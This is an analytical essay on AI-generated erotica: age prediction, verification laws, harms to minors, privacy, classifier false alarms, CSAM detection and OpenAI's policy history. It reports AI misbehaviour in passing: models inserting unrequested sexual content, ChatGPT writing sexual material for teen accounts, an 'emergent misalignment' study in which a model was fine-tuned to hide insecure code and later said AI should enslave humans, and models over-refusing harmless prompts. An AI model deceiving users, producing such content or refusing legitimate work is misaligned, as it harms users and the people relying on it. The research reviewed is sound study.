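Twelve million is an estimate of how many minors the system would have mistaken for adults, and many of them would never have asked for erotica. Teenagers who give their true age when they sign up are restricted without the system having to predict their age, and the press accounts don't make clear whether the 12 percent includes them. If half of the 100 million had given their true age and the rate applied only to the rest, the number would be 6 million. OpenAI also dropped the adult mode before launch, so nobody got erotica through it. However, the figure leaves out minors who would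 have borrowed an adult's account. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing thought that minors would inevitably find ways around the protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The company replied to the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

A second figure appeared about two weeks later. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which relies on the Financial Times, gives an error rate of over 10 percent, as does Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Neither article specifies how many errors were minors classified as adults and how many were adults classified as minors. The Next Web (2026) puts the rate at about 10 percent and interprets this as meaning the system could misclassify one user in ten. If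 so, most of the mistakes could have concerned adults, because there are more of them. This figure and the earlier one may measure different things, so they can't show whether the system had improved. No later error rate seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### How a stricter threshold moves the errors

An age-prediction model typically gives each account a score, and the company chooses the score above which it treats the user as an adult. Raising that threshold keeps out more minors but also blocks more adults.

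The size of the trade-off depends on how well the scores separate minors from adults, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose there are 100 million minors and 900 million adults, each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the average adult scores 2.5 standard deviations higher than the average minor. The last figure is invented, and the table shows its consequences.

| Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors | Adults as a share of all accounts placed in the teen version |
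|---|---|---|
| 12% (12 million) | 9% (83 million) | 49% |
| 5% (5 million) | 20% (177 million) | 65% |
| 1% (1 million) | 43% (388 million) | 80% |

Cutting the number of minors who pass as adults from 12 million to 1 million would put about 300 million more adults in the teen version. Reducing both errors requires a better model. If the averages for minors and adults were 4 standard deviations apart, letting through 1 percent of minors would put about 5 percent of adults, or 42 million people, in the teen version.

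Wrongly placing an adult in the teen version does less harm than letting a minor through, because the adult can appeal, whereas a child can't undo having read something disturbing. A company could therefore reasonably accept several misplaced adults for each minor it stops. But those adults must either accept the restrictions or submit a selfie or a document, so with a strict threshold, a large minority of adults would face this choice even though the company uses age prediction.

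### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists among the signals how long an account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that a user is probably a minor, ChatGPT limits sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, along with gore and some other material. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age.

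ChatGPT soon placed some adults in its teen version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that they considered the appeal process an invasion of privacy. They have to appeal through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Users may cover the number on the document. Persona deletes the material within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but not the picture.

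OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once Persona has verified that person. An adult who doesn't want his habits analyzed by a model can therefore stop this, but only by showing his face or passport to another company. This option isn't available for every account.

Even an accurate age check is also not enough if the model still writes sexual content for users registered as minors. In April 2025 the news site TechCrunch set up accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, and ChatGPT wrote sexual content for them after a few messages. The News Chronicle's *OpenAI Fixing ChatGPT Error That Gave Sexual Content to Teen Users* reports that OpenAI blamed a bug and promised to fix it. OpenAI had relaxed ChatGPT's handling of sensitive subjects two months earlier, which may have made the failure more likely.

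On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study tools inside the ordinary product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically enrols anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The new rules forbid romantic language and sexual roleplay, and the chatbot should not imply that it has feelings. OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026).

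### Early tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The most thorough early test comes from Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families. Its researchers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, mainly because it handled mental-health crises badly and seldom alerted parents. The product did better on sexual content. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that it refused explicit sexual roleplay and romantic relationships.

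These refusals protect only teenagers whom OpenAI has identified. The researchers also used accounts registered to adults and hinted that the user was young. The Indian Express article *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that they sent 982 prompts over a week, with references to middle school, puberty and needing a lift from a parent. Some prompts gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

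This does not yield an error rate comparable to the 12 percent. The accounts were few and artificial, and a system that relies on long-term habits may need more than a week. Roughly 140 prompts a day is also unusual for a 13-year-old. Still, a user saying he is 13 is about as clear a signal as a system could get, and OpenAI had promised to be cautious when in doubt. A child who lies about his age at registration and later admits it seems to have a good chance of keeping the adult version.

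OpenAI disputes the report. In Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, a spokesperson says that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts to parents, but not the accounts that stayed in the adult version. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute at Common Sense Media that ran the tests, so the institute has no obvious financial reason to be harsh. The tests were also limited because they did not cover images or voice, all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

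### What people do when a site checks ages

Laws that require pornography sites to check ages offer a larger test of how people respond. Louisiana's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect in January 2023, and more than 20 states have followed. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied the effects using Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted average of states that didn't, a method called synthetic control. The average had matched the state's searches before the law, so they used it to estimate what would have happened without one.

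Lang and colleagues found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site were 51 percent lower than in the comparison, while searches for the largest noncompliant site were 48.1 percent higher. Searches for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be somewhere else, also rose by about 24 percent.

The first two percentages don't cancel out, because they have different bases. If people had made 100 searches for the first site and 50 for the second, the first would have lost 51 and the second would have gained 24, so more than half of the lost searches would have gone elsewhere or stopped. Search counts also miss the many visits people make by typing an address directly.

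A more serious limit is that Google Trends doesn't record ages. The laws did what legislators wanted if the missing searches came from 14-year-olds, but they deterred lawful reading and viewing if the searches came from adults who did not want to upload a driving licence. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, compared searches for "VPN" and "free porn" before and after such laws took effect. He argues that the laws may burden adults more than they protect minors, who are especially good at using VPNs. His data can't show that, because they don't separate minors from adults either. *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs*, an article in the identity industry trade publication Biometric Update, criticizes his paper for making familiar mistakes.

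Britain has required effective age checks for online pornography since 25 July 2025. The web traffic firm Similarweb estimates that British visits to Pornhub fell from about 3.2 million a day in July to 2 million in early August, while some smaller and less regulated sites gained visitors. Ofcom, the regulator, found that daily use of VPN apps roughly doubled, to nearly 1.5 million people in August, before falling to around a million in the autumn. Traffic from British viewers using VPNs appears to come from other countries, so the fall in British visits overstates the fall in viewing.

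The law probably made children less likely to come across pornography by accident on large sites, since someone who isn't looking for it has no reason to install a VPN. It is less likely to stop a determined 16-year-old. The same would probably hold for erotic chatbots, because Lang and colleagues found that users who met an age check often looked for a site without one, and a teenager whom ChatGPT refuses can look for a companion app with weaker rules.

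### What exposure does to minors

Researchers can't ethically assign children at random to view pornography, so nearly all the evidence comes from surveys. Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg (2016) reviewed 20 years of them. Adolescents who used more pornography tended to have more permissive views about sex and, less consistently, more stereotyped beliefs about men and women. They were also more likely to have had intercourse and to report sexual aggression, as perpetrators or victims. But heavier users were also more often boys, more advanced in puberty and more thrill-seeking, and they had more troubled families, any of which could explain part of the pattern.

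Jane Brown and Kelly L'Engle (2009) surveyed American pupils in early adolescence and again two years later. Boys who had seen more sexually explicit media by the first survey reported sexually harassing others more at the second, even after the researchers adjusted for some other differences. Ybarra's contrast between violent and other material suggests that what a child sees matters more than whether the child has seen anything sexual, although neither study rules out a common cause of the viewing and the behaviour.

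Distress is a more immediate harm. In 2011, Sonia Livingstone and colleagues reported results from EU Kids Online, a survey of children aged 9 to 16 in 25 European countries. Fourteen percent had seen sexual images online in the past year, and about a third of those children, or roughly one in 20 of all those surveyed, were bothered by them. Most children did not yet have smartphones. More recently, the Children's Commissioner for England surveyed people aged 16 to 21 just before the British checks began. Seventy percent had seen online pornography. They first saw it at an average age of 13, more often by accident than on purpose. Age checks on large sites are best suited to reducing accidental exposure.

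These studies covered images and film. Hardly any evidence exists on how a written sexual story affects a 15-year-old, and schools and libraries have long given teenagers novels with sexual scenes. Interactive erotica may affect them differently, because the child takes part and the chatbot replies. In the best-known case, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024, sued Character.AI, alleging that its characters had drawn him into sexual and romantic conversations. A lawsuit can show that a terrible outcome is possible, but not how often such conversations do harm or what part the sexual content played.

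Uncertainty about whether sexual roleplay harms its users is a reason to leave adults alone. That reason is weaker for children, since Mill accepted people's mistakes because they are mature enough to run their own lives. A provider can therefore refuse sexual roleplay to minors without proof that it harms them. Evidence about harm matters more in deciding how much inconvenience adults should bear to make the refusal effective.

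### What the law requires

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the US Supreme Court considered whether a state may make adults prove their age before they see material that is lawful for them. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, had challenged a 2023 Texas law that requires age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

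Much depended on how strictly the Court would examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review, the most lenient, requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of the law, while the appeals court had applied rational-basis review and let the age checks stand.

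The Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the Texas law under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the law directly burdens adults' access to speech because of its content, and that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to such laws before. In 2004, the Court had kept a similar federal law on hold, partly because filters on home computers might protect children while burdening adults less. Kagan thought the Texas law might pass even strict scrutiny, but she wanted the state to show that it could not protect children in a less burdensome way.

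The decision matters more for dedicated erotic generators than for general-purpose assistants. Sexual material almost certainly makes up less than a third of what ChatGPT writes, so the Texas law would not cover ChatGPT even if it wrote erotica for anyone who asked. The case concerned pornography websites, and the Court did not consider stories that an AI system writes on request.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires highly effective age checks for pornography but explicitly exempts content that consists only of text, even with emoji. This duty therefore doesn't apply when a chatbot writes an erotic story for a British user, but it would apply to explicit pictures and apparently to spoken erotica. Telepolis.pl's *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona* notes that many countries similarly treat written erotica more leniently, which would have made OpenAI's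 plan for a text-only adult mode easier to carry out.

Since March 2026, Australia has required AI companion chatbot services that could have sexually explicit conversations to keep minors out of them. The requirement comes from industry codes that the country's online safety regulator registered in 2025. Asking users for their birth date is not enough to comply.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Neither prohibition seems to cover a written love scene between invented characters. Because the duty depends on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, an operator that never checks ages may have fewer obligations than one that does. New York's law,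 in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond to talk of suicide, but it does not require age checks.

### The privacy objection

A record that someone proved his age to read erotica is much more sensitive than a record that he bought beer. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had breached an outside customer-support firm and may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Techdirt argues that such leaks are the predictable result of laws that force companies to collect documents they don't want and pass them to contractors they don't fully control. ChatGPT's appeal process also relies on a contractor, Persona, whose seven-day deletion limit reduces what a thief could find there, as long as the company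 deletes everything on time.

The objection holds even if nothing leaks, because an adult who fears exposure may give up lawful reading. This fear may explain some of the drop in searches in the American study. Dworkin tolerated embarrassment only as a by-product, so if a less revealing check would protect children equally well, insisting on the more revealing one starts to look like a penalty on the reader. The European Data Protection Board took a similar position in February 2025, when it called for age assurance to be "the least intrusive possible", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, which also describes American state laws as a patchwork with conflicting approaches to privacy.

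Engineers have an answer to part of this, in the form of proofs that reveal only age:

1. A public office or a bank that already knows the user's birth date puts a digitally signed credential on his phone.
2. The chatbot service asks whether he is over 18.
3. The phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date. This is called a zero-knowledge proof, because it reveals nothing else.
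4. The service checks the proof and learns only that the answer is yes.

The European Commission published a design for an age-checking app in July 2025, and several member states agreed to test it. If the app works as intended, the service a person visits never learns their name, and the issuer of the proof of age never learns which service they visited.

Such proofs still exclude people who have no official document or suitable phone. They are also easier to share, because a service that can't tell who is behind a proof can't easily tell when an older brother has lent his phone. Tying the proof more closely to one person, for example with a fresh face scan each time, makes it less convenient and perhaps less private. The proofs also don't make erotic chat anonymous. A user of a hosted chatbot usually has an account with an email address and often a payment card, and the company may keep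 every message. No age check can protect those messages, which reveal far more about him than his date of birth does.

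## How permitting erotica affects the enforcement of other rules

A company that permits erotica about invented adults still has to keep its chatbot from producing other content, especially sexual content about children and real people. Permitting erotica might make this harder even if every reader is an adult and every permitted story is harmless. Enforcement spillover is the effect that permitting one kind of content has on how well a developer can enforce its bans on other kinds. This effect could also be good, for example if permitting erotica drew users away from services that enforce almost nothing.

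### Why permission could weaken other bans

Under a ban on all sexual content, a system can refuse any request it recognises as sexual without working out how old the characters are or whether they are real people. Once a developer permits erotica about invented adults, its system has to determine both, often from very little text. A romance set in a school might be about two teachers or about pupils. When a character in a roleplay says he can't go on living, the user may be writing melodrama or describing himself. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress can become less reliable in long conversations, which roleplays often are.

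Forbidden requests can also look like permitted ones. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who sought sexual content about minors through stories and roleplay, forms that lawful erotica also takes.

Even a company that bans erotica has to sort requests. OpenAI reports requests for CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States, and bans the accounts that made them. Someone who asks for an ordinary love scene should get only a refusal, so the company has to tell the two users apart even if it refuses both. A ban does help in doubtful cases, because a system that mistakes a 16-year-old character for an adult still won't write the story.

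Permitting erotica might also change how the model responds to other requests. Developers teach a model when to refuse partly through examples, and it generalises from them to new requests. If they train it to accept many requests that it used to refuse, it may start to accept some that they still want it to refuse.

The remaining problem is volume, because more sexual traffic means more doubtful cases for somebody to check.

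### How rare violations produce false alarms

Suppose users send 10 million sexual requests in a month and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, ask for something forbidden. A classifier catches 95 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, but they lead to a result that is typical of any search for something rare:

- The classifier catches 9,500 forbidden requests and misses 500.
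- It wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,990,000 lawful requests, which is 99,900 false alarms.
- Of its 109,400 flags, 9,500 are correct, or about 9 percent.

The classifier is right about 99 percent of all requests and still wrong about 91 percent of those it flags. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of requests that are forbidden, *s* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of lawful requests that it wrongly flags. When *p* is very small, the false alarms outnumber the correct flags unless *f* is very small too.

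Suppose permitting erotica brings in ten times as many lawful requests, while the number of forbidden ones stays the same. The last row is based on a reviewer taking one minute per flag and working 160 hours a month.

| | Original example | Ten times as many lawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests missed | 500 | 500 |
| False alarms | 99,900 | 999,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 0.9% |
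| Reviewers needed | 11 | 105 |

The extra lawful requests do not cause the classifier to miss more forbidden ones, but they make its flags much more expensive to check. The company could hire another 94 reviewers, block everything the classifier flags and refuse about a million lawful requests a month, or set the classifier to flag less and let more forbidden requests through. Only the last choice would weaken enforcement of the other rules, and a company short of money or staff may well make it. The number missed would also rise if permitting erotica attracted people who wanted forbidden material. With 20,000 forbidden requests, the same classifier would miss 1,000.

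A broad ban has misses of its own. If a detector for sexual content of any kind caught 99 percent of the original 10,000 forbidden requests, 100 would get through, compared with 500 under permission. But that advantage depends on the detector. The research classifier that Gupta and colleagues ran on WildChat missed about three in ten explicit conversations, and a ban enforced that loosely would let 3,000 through. (In practice the model's own refusals would stop some of these under either policy.)

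How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does with flagged content. An adult who loses one story to a false alarm is only slightly inconvenienced. Reporting him to the authorities based on flags that are right 9 percent of the time would be indefensible, so a person has to check the flag first. OpenAI says its human experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it.

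### OpenAI's trouble drawing the line

OpenAI first banned erotica partly because it could not separate one kind from another. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, traces the ban to early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Executives noticed that much of the traffic from one customer, a text adventure game called AI Dungeon, was sexual. The game sometimes introduced violent sexual exploitation that the player had not asked for, or turned a tame scene into a much more intense one. OpenAI's interface for developers also sometimes added sexual themes to stories about families.

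The company removed AI Dungeon from its platform and banned erotica in late 2021. According to former insiders, its moderation tools were "too blunt" to separate the mainstream erotica the company was willing to allow from depictions of minors or of sex without consent. Staff also worried that erotica would crowd out other uses of the platform. The episode suggests that the system has to check each reply as well as each request, because a model can introduce forbidden content into a permitted conversation without any prompting.

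Moderation tools have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and some of its classifiers take context into account. Yet the company had similar trouble with its planned adult mode. The Journal's sources said it struggled to lift the restrictions on erotica while still blocking scenes of abuse. The Next Web, relying on the Financial Times, reports that the models had been trained to avoid sexual content and that engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the training data included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. heise online, summarising the same report, places the filtering problem in the training material. That would be a different task, because engineers can clean a dataset once, before training, but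 have to filter outputs for as long as the product runs.

These accounts are the most direct evidence that permitting erotica makes other rules harder to enforce, but they come from anonymous sources and include no error rates. Part of the difficulty may have come from reversing earlier training, so a developer that had planned for erotica from the start might have less trouble. The accounts don't show that the problem was unsolvable, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop working on it.

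### How narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user it was insecure. When they asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were alarming, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

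In a second version, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the effect disappeared. The effect seems to have depended on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving somebody. Stories that adults openly ask for are more like the second version, which is a reason to doubt that training on ordinary erotica would make a model worse in general. Training on a dataset that presented abuse as normal might still have that effect.

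Further training on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, though less dramatically. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a public set of everyday instructions and answers, such as recipes and summaries. The share of harmful test requests that it fully answered rose from about 5 percent to about 30 percent. Training on erotica can presumably weaken refusals this much too.

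But Qi and colleagues studied what happens when a customer retrains a finished model. A developer can include examples of the refusals it wants to keep and test the result before release. The damage is also sometimes easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the effect Betley's team had discovered. None of these researchers trained a model on erotica, so its effect on other refusals is unknown.

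### Why image generators are a harder case

A general-purpose text model can hardly avoid learning about both sex and children, since medicine, law and literature deal with both. A developer that permits erotica in text is therefore mostly deciding which requests the model accepts. Permitting it in an image generator also affects what the developer puts into the training data.

These generators can combine things they learned separately. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, warns in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) that a model trained on both adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children may be able to produce CSAM even if it was trained on none. Thorn advises developers of open-source models to do their best to keep the two kinds of material out of the same training data, whether for images, video or audio. Stability AI, the company behind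 Stable Diffusion, commits to this separation in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*.

A developer can follow the advice by leaving out either kind of picture. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, describes removing adult material, which suits a company that bans pornography anyway. Removing it may make the model's output worse. Fortune (2025) quotes Justin Maier, co-founder of a site for sharing image models, who thinks that training on "mature themes" made the models better at depicting anatomy in general.

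A developer that wants to permit pornography has to remove images of children from the training data instead of removing pornography, and its model may then be unable to illustrate a schoolbook or a birthday card. Within a single image model, permitting pornography therefore conflicts with protecting children. A company could avoid this conflict by using a separate model for adult images, but only if removing children from that model's training data prevents it from generating sexual images of them.

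Removing children from training data does not seem to work very well yet. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) reports that no earlier dataset existed for testing such removal, although Thorn had recommended it the year before. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on two public collections after researchers filtered out children. The models could still generate children, though these looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Imperfect filtering seems to have weakened the models' ability to depict children without removing it, and someone who looks six years older may still be a minor.

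Thorn's advice doesn't require developers to ban adult content. The companies that adopted its principles in April 2024, listed by OpenAI (2024), include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Maier's company, Civitai, which had deliberately allowed mature material. Banning adult content is also not enough to protect children. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a report on the first year, found that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to CSAM when developers use them to clean training data. Thorn supplies specialised detection software, so it has an interest in this finding, but the finding is plausible because software built to recognise nudity isn't trained to recognise abuse.

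The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed, has published the best-known figures on AI-generated CSAM. According to TechBriefly (2026), the IWF counted over 8,000 instances in the first half of 2025, 14 percent more than a year earlier. The IWF also found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

These counts show that the problem is growing, but not whether permitting adult content contributes to it, because they don't compare services that permit pornography with those that ban it. The counts also depend partly on how hard the IWF's analysts look. Offenders have made a great deal of this material by running Stable Diffusion on their own computers, which a policy for ChatGPT can't affect.

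### OpenAI's new detection tool

Companies detect CSAM images in two main ways. In hash matching, software computes a digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. This rarely makes a false match, but it can't recognise images that nobody has reported before, including every newly generated one. Classifiers instead analyse the content of the image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for other developers, covers both methods.

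OpenAI announced a new image classifier, developed with NCMEC's help, on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The classifier scores each image to help reviewers decide what to look at first, and separately indicates whether AI may have made the image.

According to Infobae, a test on pictures users had uploaded led OpenAI to estimate that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool and find about the same number of abusive ones. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse as those flagged by the existing tool. This second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with only 52 percent as many flags raises their share by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

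These results are OpenAI's own, and Kumari describes them as early internal evaluations in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Two early users of the classifier, fal and SafetyKit, also reported figures, though neither is an independent evaluator. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence alerts as new abuse material, and SafetyKit said the classifier detected 90 percent of drawings and animations that sexualised minors.

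An improvement of this size would cut the number of flags reviewers must check in the earlier example from 109,400 to about 57,000, of which 17 percent would be correct. The 500 misses would remain. OpenAI's figures don't include the share of abusive images that both of its tools miss. The classifier also examines only images, so reviewers can't use it to check whether the characters in an erotic story are adults.

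Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Creating or possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, and OpenAI says this extends to testing models with it, even in simulation. The law protects children, but it also leaves developers less certain how well their safeguards work here than in other areas, which is a reason for caution about any policy that relies on them.

OpenAI also changed the penalties for users who try to get CSAM from ChatGPT. They now see a warning and a link to specialist help, and lose access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a longer suspension, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. Gradual penalties are sensible when many flags are wrong, because an adult flagged by mistake gets their account back the next day.

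### What a broad ban costs

A company that bans erotica also has to distinguish content meant to arouse from everything else people say about sex. This is difficult, and even if the company's rule forbids only arousing content, its software will mistakenly refuse some of the rest.

Stricter blocking of pornography can also block much more health information, a problem web filters had long before chatbots. Caroline Richardson and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, tested filters of the kind that American schools and libraries used. At the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked 87 percent of pornography sites and 1.4 percent of health sites. At the most restrictive, they blocked 91 percent of pornography sites and 24 percent of health sites. Even at the least restrictive setting, they blocked about a tenth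 of the health sites found by searching for some terms related to sexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay".

The same thing can happen to a language model's training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a widely used collection whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. Only about 31 percent of the removed pages they sampled were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science or law, and the filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people than most other pages. A model trained on such a collection has less text about those people's lives to learn from, whatever its developer later decides about erotica.

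Finished models make similar mistakes when they refuse requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) created a test called *XSTest*, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6 percent. The prompts covered many subjects besides sex, and newer models generally do better. But the gap between two models of the same year shows that over-refusal depends a good deal on how carefully developers train their models, as well as on how much they ban.

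Gay and transgender writers have a particular reason to worry about bans on erotica, because people have often treated a kiss between two men as more sexual than one between a man and a woman. Some OpenAI employees compared the logic of the erotica ban to that of old bans on LGBT content. A company can enforce a ban on erotica without this bias, but it has to test for the bias, for example by submitting the same love scene with different couples.

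Permitting adult erotica would change little for a survivor who wants help writing about her childhood abuse, because her subject is a child. Either a broad or a narrow ban could stop her unless the system recognized that she was describing a crime against herself. According to Kumari, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when people disclose such abuse. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots refuse to help survivors.

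As with age checks, wrongly refusing a request and wrongly allowing one are not equally bad. A developer may reasonably accept many wrong refusals to prevent one sexual image of a real child. It should accept far fewer to prevent a story about invented adults from straying into a forbidden theme, since no real person appears in it.

### Whether a ban sends users to worse services

If one company refuses to provide erotica, people can go to another. Fortune reports that about 29 million people use chatbots made for romance or sex, and Axios says demand for erotic AI content is booming but hard to track. According to 404 Media, people use specialised erotic services, models they run themselves, and general-purpose assistants, which they use for erotic roleplay whether or not the rules allow it.

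If these services have weaker safeguards, a ban at a large company could make overall enforcement worse. The large company can afford specialist reviewers and reports what they find to NCMEC, while a small one may do neither. A reader who only wants a story about two adults might also end up using a system that adds material he didn't ask for, as AI Dungeon did.

This argument is plausible, and the American study of age checks gives it some support, since searches for a pornography site without checks rose when a larger site introduced them. But the existence of other services doesn't show how many people a ban drives to them. Someone looking for forbidden material also has good reason to avoid a company that reports its users, whatever it lets adults read. Permitting erotica would therefore mostly bring back lawful readers, which would protect other people only if less strict services had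 been changing what those readers wanted.

### Measuring the effect of permission

No published study seems to isolate the effect of permission itself. Comparing companies doesn't work, because those that permit more may differ in other ways. xAI offered a "spicy" mode and also failed to stop Grok from undressing real people, but a general lack of caution could explain both. The timing of ChatGPT's April 2025 failure with teenagers' accounts, soon after OpenAI had relaxed its handling of sensitive subjects, fits enforcement spillover, but a bug could also explain it. (Errors in age prediction are a separate problem, because they affect who receives permitted content and not whether the model produces forbidden content.)

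A developer could measure the effect by training two versions of the same model, one that writes erotica and one that refuses, and randomly assigning verified adults to each. It would need to count forbidden outputs per user rather than per sexual request, because allowing erotica adds so many lawful requests that the second rate could fall even if the total number of forbidden outputs rose.

Finding the misses would be the hardest part, since nobody reviews conversations that the classifier doesn't flag. In the original example, there is one miss in every 20,000 sexual requests, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million requests to find 100 misses. It would be much less work to give both versions the same few thousand test requests, some clearly lawful, some clearly forbidden and many in between. The law limits how far such tests can cover children, but they could cover real people,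 sex without consent and users in crisis.

According to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, OpenAI wanted to study the long-term effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment on users before deciding whether to permit erotica. The test-request comparison would take far less time, and OpenAI could have run it on the models its engineers had already trained.

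## OpenAI's rules on erotica from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI loosened its written rules on erotica in February 2025, promised in October 2025 to loosen them much further, and put that further change on hold in March 2026. Its rules are set out in the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to respond, and the usage policies, which tell people what they may do with those models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers only the model, while the product also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. A request that complies with the usage policies can therefore still be refused.

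### The first Model Spec

OpenAI presented the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the draft's rule on sexual content, which barred the model from producing anything "Not Safe For Work". OpenAI defined this as "content that would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting", and its examples included erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity.

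This rule concerns manners more than harm. An erotic story about two fictional adults and a string of slurs have little in common except that both are inappropriate in an office meeting. In Feinberg's terms, both are matters of offence, but someone chatting alone at home has no colleagues present to offend.

In a comment below the rule, which Windows Central also quotes, OpenAI wrote that developers and users should be able to use its services as they see fit, within its usage policies. It was therefore looking into whether it could responsibly offer such content in "age-appropriate contexts". The company called deepfakes "out of the question".

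### The revision of February 2025

Some users and developers responded to the first draft by asking for a "grown-up mode". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with them in December 2024, according to an article from The Verge reposted by TechYes.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 12 February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) justified the revision on the grounds of intellectual freedom and users' control over the model, and did not mention erotica. It said that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model does not cause significant harm "to the user or others".

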